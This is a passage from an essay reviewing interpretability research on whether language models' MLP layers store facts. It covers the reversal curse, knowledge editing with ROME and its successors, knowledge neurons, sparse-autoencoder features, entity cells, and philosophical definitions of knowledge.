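Models that learn facts by ordinary training fail in the same way. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for instance that a fictitious Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When the description came before the name in the training sentences, the largest model supplied the name from the description in 96.7% of cases, but the description from the name in only 0.1%. When the name came first in training, the right name was no more probable than a random one given the description. Unlike a ROME edit, this training did not have to override a true fact and was not confined to one MLP matrix.

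The pattern also appears with real people, although the evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. But when a prompt states the fact, models reverse it easily, which fits IKE's much better scores. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, and that adding reversed text to the training reduces it.

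A failure of symmetry is therefore weak evidence about MLP layers in particular, because models that generate text from left to right often fail the same test on facts they learned in the normal way, wherever those facts are stored. The failure would count against MLP layers if normally learned facts passed the test and edited facts did not.

More recent work shows that the outcome of an edit depends on the model as well as the editor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models on a dataset of relations. Some came to represent a relation roughly as a matrix that links the vectors of two entities. These were the only models in which an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse and to other facts that depend on it.

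The clearest evidence about MLP layers comes from diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) adapted causal tracing to these models in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. They found that attention in the first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the position of the entity, and that the next MLP layers use this mixture to look up the fact. Based on this finding, they designed an edit that changes only early MLP layers but fits separate new values for the forward and reverse directions. On Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the share of correct reverse answers rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another.

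This result supports Niu and colleagues against the lesson Hase and colleagues drew, because a better understanding of the mechanism led to a better edit. But it also counts against Niu and colleagues' claim that changing only MLP weights is not enough, at least for this kind of model.

Even so, a model could pass the symmetry test without storing what the test is meant to detect, a single fact that works in both directions. Guo and colleagues' method writes the reverse association explicitly. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found signs that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

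### What should follow from an edit

Both of Niu and colleagues' criteria depend on knowing the correct consequences of an edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that these are often unknown. Philosophers have long studied how a rational person should revise beliefs given new information, but they have not agreed on a general answer. New information can be consistent with several possibilities. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The right conclusion also depends on one's other beliefs and on the source of the information, which an edit normally doesn't include.

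The same difficulty applies to Rome. If Rome is the capital of Canada, Italy may have moved its capital, the two countries may share one, or Canada may have its own city called Rome. Only the first possibility clearly requires the model to stop associating the Italian city with Italy. It is still reasonable to expect a weaker form of symmetry, in which the edit at least makes "Canada" more probable after "Rome is the capital of". Most of the edits that Xu and colleagues measured failed this weaker test too.

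Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from a database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model provides a definite standard by giving the exact probability that each related statement should have after an edit. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these, so edits generalise poorly even where the right answer is known.

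*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes "superficial editing", in which an edited model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one in certain contexts. Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods on LLaMA-3 8B with three types of context. In one type, models edited with two newer methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, reverted to the old fact in 70% and 73% of cases, although 95% and 100% of the edits had worked on the plain question. In another, they reverted in 39% and 35% of cases. Models edited with ROME reverted in 38% to 62% of cases. These rates do not apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem.

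Xie and colleagues traced the reversals mainly to attention heads in later layers, which moved the old answer to the position where the model makes its prediction. The MLP layers at that position tended to make the old answer less probable. The contexts were related to the old answer, so some of the attention heads may have copied it from the prompt instead of retrieving it as a stored fact. But they also found directions in the heads' weights that encode the old answer. If that is right, an edit to MLP weights can leave part of the original fact in place elsewhere in the model, as Niu and colleagues suspected.

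## Do MLP neurons hold facts or patterns?

Niu and colleagues based their conclusion about what MLP neurons store mainly on edits that fail or do not carry over. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If some neurons or weights stored a piece of knowledge, editing them would change the model's answer, and the change would hold for equivalent statements.
2. Suppressing knowledge neurons rarely changes the answer. ROME usually changes it, but the change often fails to hold when the fact is reversed or a term is replaced.
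3. The neurons' effects follow how often words occur together, even where grammar allows either word.
4. So MLP neurons store token expression patterns and not knowledge, "either linguistic or factual".

Niu and colleagues base their demand for equivalent statements on a principle from philosophy, that replacing a term with an equivalent one should not make a true sentence false. They add that whatever ROME changes has none of the properties that philosophers since Aristotle have associated with knowledge. They accept Geva and colleagues' finding that MLP neurons store text patterns, but reject the later step of calling the stored values knowledge.

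The conclusion conflates three claims: that these methods fail to find facts, that MLP weights hold no facts, and that the model has no knowledge. The experiments most directly test the first. Niu and colleagues do not say outright that models know nothing, and they call models' recall of facts impressive. But they want researchers to drop "misbegotten metaphors about knowledge and human reasoning", which suggests their doubts extend beyond the MLP layers.

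### Why an edit can fail when the fact is there

If thousands of neurons each made "Ottawa" slightly more probable, suppressing four of them would hardly matter, yet the MLP weights would still hold the fact. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, designed layers that store facts in this distributed way. They treat a fact as a pair of vectors, $\mathbf{k}_i$ for the subject and $\mathbf{v}_i$ for the answer. A layer stores the fact if its output for $\mathbf{k}_i$ matches $\mathbf{v}_i$ better than any other answer. Their simplest design is

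$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \Big(\sum_i \mathbf{v}_i\,\phi(\mathbf{k}_i)^{\top}\Big)\,\phi(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \phi(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}\odot\mathbf{G}\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\phi(\mathbf{x})$ is the vector of the neurons' activations, $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{G}$ are random matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each fact adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to the output weights, which is the same kind of change that a ROME edit makes.

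Suppose the layer has two neurons, with activations (2, 1) for Canada and (−1, 1) for France. For Canada, the layer returns 5 times the Ottawa vector, minus the Paris vector, so Ottawa is the better match. Both neurons contribute to both facts, so neither is "the neuron for Ottawa".

Storing facts this way is also efficient. Choosing one of 1,024 answers takes 10 bits, so 1,024 independent facts of this kind take at least 10,240 bits. Garcia and colleagues proved that the number of parameters their layer needs grows at the same rate as this minimum, provided the vectors point evenly in all directions. They say that storing facts in individual neurons scales worse. A search for a few neurons per fact could therefore fail because the layer stores facts efficiently.

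They also tested such layers inside a one-layer transformer that had learned which author wrote which book. To edit 10% of the facts, they replaced the whole MLP layer with one trained on the revised list. The edited model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines how well it gives the new answers, keeps the others and handles paraphrases. AlphaEdit, the best existing method they tried, scored 0.550. But they had designed the model around a fact-storing layer, so the experiment shows that an MLP layer can work this way without showing that ordinary training produces such layers.

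The design also exposes a weakness in the argument from symmetry. A layer that maps Canada to Ottawa does not map Ottawa to Canada unless its designer adds that as a separate fact. Without that addition, the layer would fail the symmetry test even though it was built to store facts. Niu and colleagues could reply that a one-way link between two vectors is just what they mean by a pattern, in which case the disagreement is about what to call knowledge.

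### What counts as knowledge

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They tried three of these on Llama 3 8B with a single statement, that platypuses are mammals.

| Definition | A model knows a statement if | Does Llama 3 know it? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | it is true, and the model believes it and all that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | No |
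| Justified true belief | it is true, and the model believes it and has a justification | Yes |
| Knowledge as basic | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Not tested |
| Intellectual virtue | it is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Not tested |
| Useful prediction | it is true, and the model probably believes it and its relevant consequences | Yes |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. This contradiction rules out knowledge as true belief. But when Fierro and colleagues asked for an explanation, the model gave a correct one, which satisfied the definition that requires justification. They also accepted that the model knows the statement in the predictive sense, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right in most cases.

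Niu and colleagues' tests come closest to the definitions that require a model to believe the consequences of a statement. Even people don't meet that requirement if it is applied strictly, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The predictive version requires only belief in relevant consequences. Which country a city is the capital of is surely relevant, so the symmetry test is reasonable by that standard.

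However, an edit usually teaches the model something false. Four of the five definitions require truth, so no edit could make a model know that Rome is the capital of Canada, however well the edit generalized. At most, an edit can show whether the model treats the new statement like the things it already believes. Fierro and colleagues also point out that editing researchers tend to credit a model with knowing a fact if it fills in one blank correctly, but test edited facts on paraphrases as well. Niu and colleagues make these standards more unequal by adding reversals and synonyms to the test for edited facts without first testing the original facts the same way.

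The definitions also concern whole models rather than their parts. Only the knowledge-bank definition involves a place where knowledge is kept. Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had identified such a component in a language model, although researchers had studied components for memorization. This agrees with Niu and colleagues about neurons. But 84% of the philosophers Fierro and colleagues surveyed rejected that definition, so the lack of a knowledge bank would not persuade most of them that a model knows nothing.

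The survey had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and a third of them computer scientists. Asked whether current language models know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

### Different neurons for different wordings

Experiments can test whether the same neurons help recall a fact in all its wordings, whether or not "knowledge" is the right word for what they hold. If they do, they track more than particular tokens. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B with facts from PARAREL. Dai and colleagues had kept only the neurons that recur across wordings, but Chen and colleagues listed the neurons for each wording separately. Their consistency score is the share of all the neurons listed for a fact that appear for more than one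 wording. If one wording gives neurons a, b and c, and another gives c, d and e, the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

They classed a fact as inconsistent if its score was below a threshold. In LLaMA-3 8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent according to all three search methods they used, including Dai and colleagues'. The figure was 55% for LLaMA-2 and 42% for GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores are low regardless. In LLaMA-3, the inconsistent facts averaged 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

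Chen and colleagues next tried to erase facts by setting the weights of those facts' neurons to zero. The table gives their results for LLaMA-3 8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large rise means general damage.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
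| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those that score high and steadily across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording had more effect across wordings but badly damaged the model. The compromise in the last row ranks neurons by their average score minus a penalty for variation. Its effect across wordings was nearly as large, with far less damage, so even the different wordings of an inconsistent fact seem to share some neurons. But reliability was only about a third in every row, so most facts survived even in the wording Chen and colleagues used to find the neurons.

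They concluded that, for most facts, knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which neurons are used to answer it. To test the role of attention, they suppressed attention to the tokens that receive the most of it. The activations of the query's own knowledge neurons fell, as did the probability of the right answer, while neurons for other wordings and random neurons changed little. This shows that the neurons depend on attention, but it is weak evidence that attention selects among stored facts. An MLP layer gets all its information about other tokens through attention, so under almost any theory, suppressing attention to the important tokens would reduce the activations of the neurons that respond to them.

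Chen and colleagues present this account as a repair of the knowledge neuron thesis. They cite Niu and colleagues' charge that the thesis is oversimplified, and object that earlier critics either pointed out problems without looking for causes and solutions or abandoned the thesis altogether. But the repair is a substantial concession to Niu and colleagues, because a neuron used for a fact only in certain wordings is close to one that holds a token expression pattern.

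### Neurons or features

Another possible reason for the weak results is that single neurons are the wrong unit. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) note that a model probably stores more facts than it has neurons (Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 neurons), so each neuron would have to help store several facts. They compared neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature.

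In Gemma-2, removing the most active features lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice the effect of removing knowledge neurons. Removing the single most active feature lowered it by about 60%, three times the effect of one neuron. The features were also easier to interpret. GPT-4o mini's predictions of their activations had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real values, roughly four times the correlation for neurons. Features tied to five chosen relations stayed inactive when the input contained other facts, while neurons tied to those relations still activated.

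These features describe the whole vector that leaves a block, which includes contributions from attention and earlier layers. Their strong effect shows that the model represents the fact at that point, but not that the MLP weights stored it. But features of the MLP activations alone had only slightly less effect, so the MLP layers carry much of the relevant information.

Some single neurons have a clear function. Niu and colleagues found singular and plural neurons in BERT. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) describes the roles of 27 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 Small, but could not interpret the other 3,000 or so individually. These cases weaken the objection that neurons are too muddled to study. They do not show that neurons store facts, because grammatical number is not a fact about the world, and storing one fact may take many neurons.

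### The same neurons for different facts

The attribution search may also pick out neurons that have little to do with any particular fact. Balogh ran Dai and colleagues' search on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons, and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Setting each prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer for 17 of the 20 prompts, and by 8 percentage points on average across all 20.

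Balogh's explanation is that these neurons route information instead of storing it. They push the prediction towards common words such as "the", so removing them lets the model produce an answer that attention has already supplied. This does not fit well with the method used to find the neurons. An attribution score equals what a neuron adds to the probability of the right answer, so removing any one high-scoring neuron should lower that probability. The probability could have risen instead because the 20 neurons interact, or because the ranking includes large negative scores.

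Niu and colleagues also searched the same model for neurons linked to grammar, so their results can help check whether these neurons are general-purpose. Their appendix lists four of Balogh's eight neurons, all in layer 11. Neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 are listed for masculine pronouns such as "himself", and 2173 for singular verbs. The lists name only about 20 of this layer's neurons, so four matches are far more than random selection would give. Some overlap is likely because both searches favour influential neurons, but the matches still support Niu and colleagues' suspicion that the method does not isolate anything specific to facts.

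The result may not extend far beyond this layer. Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons in BERT, and Balogh leaves open whether the routing account applies to BERT. The last layer is also an unlikely place to look for stored facts in a model like GPT-2, since Meng and colleagues located recall in the middle layers. Balogh accepts that the middle MLP layers can promote the right answer. Balogh found that the last layer's neurons, by themselves, had the right answer among their top ten tokens for only 18 of 160 prompts. These 18 were mostly completions with few plausible options, such as "second" after "300,000 km per", and included none of the 15 capitals.

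### Neurons that respond to an entity

Some neurons in earlier layers do seem to respond to more than a particular string of tokens. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to an entity, such as a person or a city, instead of a single fact. They gave models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised these activations against 399 general prompts and scored each neuron by

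$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A neuron scores high if its activation is strong and varies little from prompt to prompt. With a mean activation of 10, the score is 50 if the standard deviation is 2 and 20 if it is 5. Yona and colleagues call the top neuron an entity cell, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

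They tested 200 well-known entities and found the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the cells were in the first six of 28 layers. To test whether recall depends on a cell, they multiplied its activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly specific for 131 of the 200 entities. But this intervention is harsher than switching a neuron off, because it reverses the cell's usual output and makes it three times as large. The results therefore show that a cell can disrupt recall of one entity, but they don't show that recall would fail without it.

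In a second experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They gave X the average vector of many entities and then activated one entity's cell. They used 109 questions for which the model had ranked the start of a right answer among its five most probable tokens when given the real name. Activating the matching cell put the start of a right answer in the top five in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell or none. The 63.3% is probably an overestimate, because they tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the cell's normal departure from the average, and reported the best.

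The search also found the same cell for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", for variants of "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages. This is hard to reconcile with the view that MLP neurons store only regularities among tokens, and it resembles what Niu and colleagues' synonymy criterion requires. However, these are only three examples, and other results suggest that tokens still matter. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the search measures activations.

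The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B has nearly the same cells, but in other model families the causal effects were weaker and less consistent. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, an entity cell may not store facts about its entity. Activating the Obama cell helps the model answer many different questions, but the answers could come from later layers that retrieve facts about Obama once the model has identified him. Yona and colleagues favour this reading and describe the cells as access points to facts distributed elsewhere in the model.
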